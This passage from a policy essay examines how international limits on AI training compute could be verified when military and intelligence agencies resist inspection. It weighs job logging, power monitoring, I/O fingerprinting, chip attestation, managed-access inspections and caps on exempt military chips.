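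Checking what the chips are used for reveals more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job, including its user, model and data. They concede that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. At that rate, a country with a million chips could still hide the work of 60,000. An intelligence agency is also unlikely to want auditors to read such a log. Belfield describes a less revealing check, in which an auditor sends puzzles to random chips. A chip that answers late is probably busy, but the auditor learns nothing about what it is doing.

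Power monitoring compares the electricity that chips draw with what their declared work should need. If an operator reports that half the chips at a site are idle but the meters show all of them running hard, the report is false. The sensors could go onto existing chips, but Baker and colleagues say that researchers have not fully worked out how to interpret the readings, and that small violations would fall within the margin of error. A 5% error at a site with 100,000 chips would hide the work of 5,000. Even without containing any intelligence reports, the readings show when an agency gets busy, and a sudden rise could warn a rival of a coming operation.

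Inspectors could also monitor the data centre's connection to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the time and hash of everything that passes through it. A hash is a short code computed from data, and nobody can work backwards from it to the data. If inspectors later ask about a particular day, the host has to show that the jobs it declared match the recorded codes. At first the inspectors learn only how much traffic there was and when, but the host may have to disclose more to answer their questions.

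On-chip reporting could in principle reveal even less. A chip would sign a certificate stating which model, code and data it had used, and Confidential Computing, a hardware security feature, would let inspectors run an agreed test on encrypted material and receive only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a government, because lone researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chinese officers would also have to trust an American-designed chip to report only what it was supposed to.

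Sending inspectors is much simpler. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start at once, by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates visits as an established and highly effective way to locate chips, but "invasive". Video inspection is less effective and intrudes mainly during setup. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls physical inspection "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests limiting what inspectors see by copying the nuclear treaties that allowed a few visits a year to count particular objects.

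Interviews with staff need no new technology. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and a lie is hard to keep up when many people have to tell it. Baker and colleagues would limit interviewers to agreed questions and give staff regular, private chances to report violations. A counterintelligence officer would see this as a scheme for introducing foreign officials to people who know secrets. A military laboratory could also assign a forbidden project to a few carefully vetted people, and it will need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the research.

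The verification methods that are ready now tend to expose the most. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, which helps governments that want an agreement quickly but is unwelcome to the agencies that would have to provide the access. Most of the alternatives need years of development, and Baker and colleagues found that the specific technical problems were getting little or no work in early 2025. Agencies that expect an eventual agreement have good reason to fund that work now, but those that hope to prevent one can withhold funding and later object, truthfully, that no safe method exists.

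### Data centres on military bases

Scher and Thiergart's list of measures includes a rule against putting AI data centres at sensitive military sites, which they rate as highly feasible within one to two years. The rule is meant to let inspectors count chips without going near unrelated military secrets, such as secret aircraft.

The United States has since moved in the opposite direction. In October 2025 the Air Force offered companies more than 3,000 acres on five bases for private AI data centres, according to Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025). One is Edwards, in California, where the Air Force tests new aircraft, including bombers. The Air Force Test Center's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* explains that the data centres will mainly serve commercial customers and that the Air Force does not promise to use them. Inspectors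 checking an ordinary company's chips might therefore have to enter a military test base.

The Air Force called the land underused, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land* reports that the president had ordered the Secretary of Defense to look for suitable sites. Nothing suggests that anyone chose these sites to keep inspectors out, but their location on military bases would give the Pentagon a sound reason to resist inspection later. Moving a finished data centre would be extremely expensive, so the cheapest remedy is probably to give each one its own road, gate and fence at the edge of the base.

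Separation would protect the bases but leave open how to handle the military's own computing. Some of it happens in commercial data centres, where companies run models for the Pentagon, and the rest is on military sites that the rule would not cover. Governments could either find a way to check the chips used for this computing or exempt them, as the European Union exempted military AI from its AI Act.

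### What an exemption could hide

Suppose an agreement exempts a military site with 10,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and a training run uses 40% of that capacity on average. The site then performs

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds and a year about 31.5 million, which gives the middle row of this table. The other rows use the same assumptions.

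| Exempt chips | Operations in 90 days | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 50,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ |

Ten thousand chips is a modest number. At $30,000 each they would cost $300 million, and by early 2025 the leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. But an exempt site with ten thousand chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than ten months. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

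Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that some of the models had used considerably less. He warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs would miss capable models and said the company had been recommending 10²⁵ since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. The exempt site would pass 10²⁵ FLOPs in 29 days.

Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, but the strongest may have needed more computing. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that training Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The exempt site would need almost two and a half years to do that many. Nesov also guesses that newer methods would need only a third as much computing for a model of the same quality, cutting the time to under ten months. The armed forces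 might not have those methods. McCandlish thinks that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a less skilled organisation would need more chips or more time. However, a state could do its experiments openly, in runs small enough to be legal, and hide only the final run.

The most ambitious draft treaty would allow almost no exemption. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, with no more than 16 H100s or their equivalent in one place outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while the exempt site would need three days. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information, but they accept the risk because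 they think unrestrained AI development could end in human extinction. Many defence officials would not share that judgement.

A cap on exempt chips would be a milder compromise. With fewer than 800 chips, a country could not reach 10²⁵ operations in a year. The cap would have to cover all exempt sites together, because ten sites of 800 chips each could combine their computing power and reach about 10²⁶. The cap would leave the armed forces with very little computing power to run models that thousands of officers might want to use at once.

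Limiting the connections between chips looks more promising. Scher and Thiergart calculated an example using Meta's Llama 3.1 model, with chips in groups of 128. Groups that train a model together have to exchange about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. A group that only answers questions in text needs at most 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less. Better training methods might cut the training figure by a factor of 10,000, to 13 megabytes per second. A limit of 125 kilobytes per second would still slow training about a hundredfold, without stopping the group from answering questions.

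Inspectors could check such a limit by looking at cables and network equipment, without seeing any code or data. Scher and Thiergart think it could be ready in under two years. Its main drawback for the armed forces is that it would interfere with the analysis of satellite photographs or drone footage, because images and video take up far more space than text.

### Managed access at a shared data centre

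British officials tested managed access at their own secret sites before it became part of the chemical weapons treaty. It could be adapted to a data centre with civilian and military customers. Such a centre might have 20,000 chips in a civilian hall and 4,000 in a locked hall where an intelligence agency translates intercepted messages. If a treaty required states to report any training run above 10²⁵ operations, inspectors could not ignore the locked hall, because its chips could reach that threshold in 72 days.

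Before the visit, the host declares how many chips are in each hall, so the inspectors learn how much computing power the agency has at this site, and the national total if they visit every site. The host could declare only the combined figure of 24,000 chips, but then the inspectors would not know how many to expect behind the locked door.

Before the inspectors arrive, staff cover signs and switch off screens. The inspectors then walk round the building with escorts and compare it with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants to check for hidden rooms or pipes. They still see where the power and cooling enter, which a saboteur would want to know.

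The inspectors then count chips. They may open any rack in the civilian hall. In the locked hall, they choose a few racks at random, and staff open only those, with the labels covered. The inspectors may still recognise the type of chip, and a rival could use that to estimate how quickly the agency works or to look for weaknesses in its hardware.

Next, inspectors check that the groups of 128 chips in the locked hall have only slow connections to each other, seal the network cabinets and point cameras at the seals. This puts foreign equipment in the agency's secret room. To make sure that it contains no hidden transmitter, the two sides could agree on a simple published design, take random samples apart, keep the cameras off the internet and store the recordings on site until the next visit. The slow connections cause a more awkward problem. At 125 kilobytes per second, loading a model the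 size of Llama would take about 75 days, so the agency needs occasional periods of fast connection, perhaps every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to monitor those periods, and might learn when the agency replaces its models.

Because the civilian hall trains models, inspectors there need to check the work itself. They repeat randomly chosen pieces of a declared training run on a small "trusted cluster". The inspectors' side supplies and guards the computers in an inner room, while the host controls the outer room, searches everyone who leaves and blocks radio signals. The company's data can go in, but only an agreed result can come out, such as whether the repeated pieces matched the declaration. Bribery could defeat this, though the company already runs that risk with its own staff.

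Even a yes-or-no result can leak a secret if the inspectors choose the question. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a series of apparently harmless tests could reveal which language a model translates best or what kinds of documents it was trained on. The host could demand to see every test in advance, but it could then prepare the model to pass. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the test secret from the host while an agreed program limits what the test can do and how much it can report.

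If the inspection succeeds, the inspectors leave confident that the civilian hall did what the company declared and that the locked hall could not have trained a large model. They still do not know what the agency's model produces or whose messages it processes, and they do not need to know either to check compliance with the treaty. The agency has revealed its chip count, some details of the building and perhaps the timing of its updates. This is a real loss of secrecy, but a much smaller one than if inspectors could read the computers. The procedure depends on a rule about the size of training runs, and most of the protection would disappear if the treaty also restricted how the agency used its model.

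### What intelligence agencies would gain

Intelligence agencies would also have much of the responsibility for catching cheats. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, and it depends least on the other side's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own work. An international AI inspectorate would probably depend on national agencies even more at first, because it would be new and few governments would want it to run spies.

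The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues explicitly assigns agencies the task of helping locate existing chips by combining supply records, electricity use, informants and intercepted communications. The United States and China would each keep the right to verify independently. An agency could use this mission to justify more satellites and analysts for decades. A guaranteed monitoring budget might win the consent of an agency that had doubts about the treaty, much as safeguards helped win over the Joint Chiefs in 1963.

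Inspections would also give the agencies information they now have to steal or guess. If China declared how many chips its armed forces had, American analysts could compare the figure with their own estimates. Even a false declaration would help them, because each contradiction would show where to look next. Presidents also have to listen when the agencies judge whether a rival has complied, as the disputes over Soviet earthquakes and SS-20 missiles showed.

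The gains and losses would fall on different people, though. An analyst who studies Chinese computing would welcome the declarations, while an officer who guards an American data centre would have to deal with Chinese visitors. The NSA does both kinds of work, so its staff might well disagree with each other. An air force that hosted inspectors would receive little of the intelligence despite bearing most of the inconvenience.

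Inspections would also benefit some countries more than others. American companies advertise their biggest data centres, so Chinese inspectors would learn little by counting the chips in them. American inspectors would probably learn far more in China, especially about the military. American agencies therefore have more reason than the PLA to favour reciprocal visits, unless they believe they already learn enough from satellites and informants. Spying also lets an agency keep what it finds without owing the other side anything in return.

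### The trouble with inspecting software

Sceptics doubt that arms control methods will work for AI. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts how inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. An AI model gives off nothing comparable, and its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, do not show from the outside whether it will obey an order to hold fire. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that research into how models work internally is too immature to provide evidence that all experts would accept.

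Software is also much easier to steal than a missile, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model itself. Llama 3.1's weights take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Access could also show a rival how to defeat the model. If inspectors tested a targeting system thoroughly enough to be sure it was safe, they would probably learn which disguises fooled it.

Such material can be too sensitive to publish even when the inspector and the company are on friendly terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had mattered to those conclusions, with cuts "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".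 But METR saw the evidence first and could disclose that cuts had been made. Between hostile states, the inspector may not be allowed to see such evidence at all, so the host would have to remove it before the visit.

Rules on how armed forces use AI would be the hardest to verify. Scher and Thiergart consider a filter that one country writes and the other runs on every request to a model, reporting only "permitted" or "not permitted". They think it could be ready in one or two years. But the filter would make mistakes, so someone, perhaps a multinational committee working on isolated computers, would have to read the requests it flagged. They note that a ban on all cybersecurity work would be easier to check than a ban on attacks alone. A request to find a weakness in a program looks much the same whether an agency means to repair or exploit it.

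Supporters of verification can answer that a treaty need not cover any of this. If it limits only the scale of training, inspectors can count chips without examining the software. Help Net Security's article, despite its doubts, also recommends starting with the computing power that armed forces use for AI. Limiting the scale of training is a good answer for frontier training runs, but it does nothing about small models. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for many narrow military purposes, and the software in an autonomous drone could easily fall below any threshold worth setting.

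Better training methods will weaken the answer further, because each improvement lets fewer chips produce the same model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic would rather base limits on several measures, including what finished models can do and how much AI contributes to developing the next one, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories. Those measures probably track danger better than the number of operations does. But an inspector would need access to the model to test its abilities and to the laboratory to judge how it does research.

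Governments could also try to restrict research that makes training cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, some for finding secret projects and others for monitoring the organisations and chips that a state has declared. It ranks them partly by how much they intrude on privacy. A defence ministry that could accept foreigners counting its chips would find it much harder to let them follow its scientists' work.
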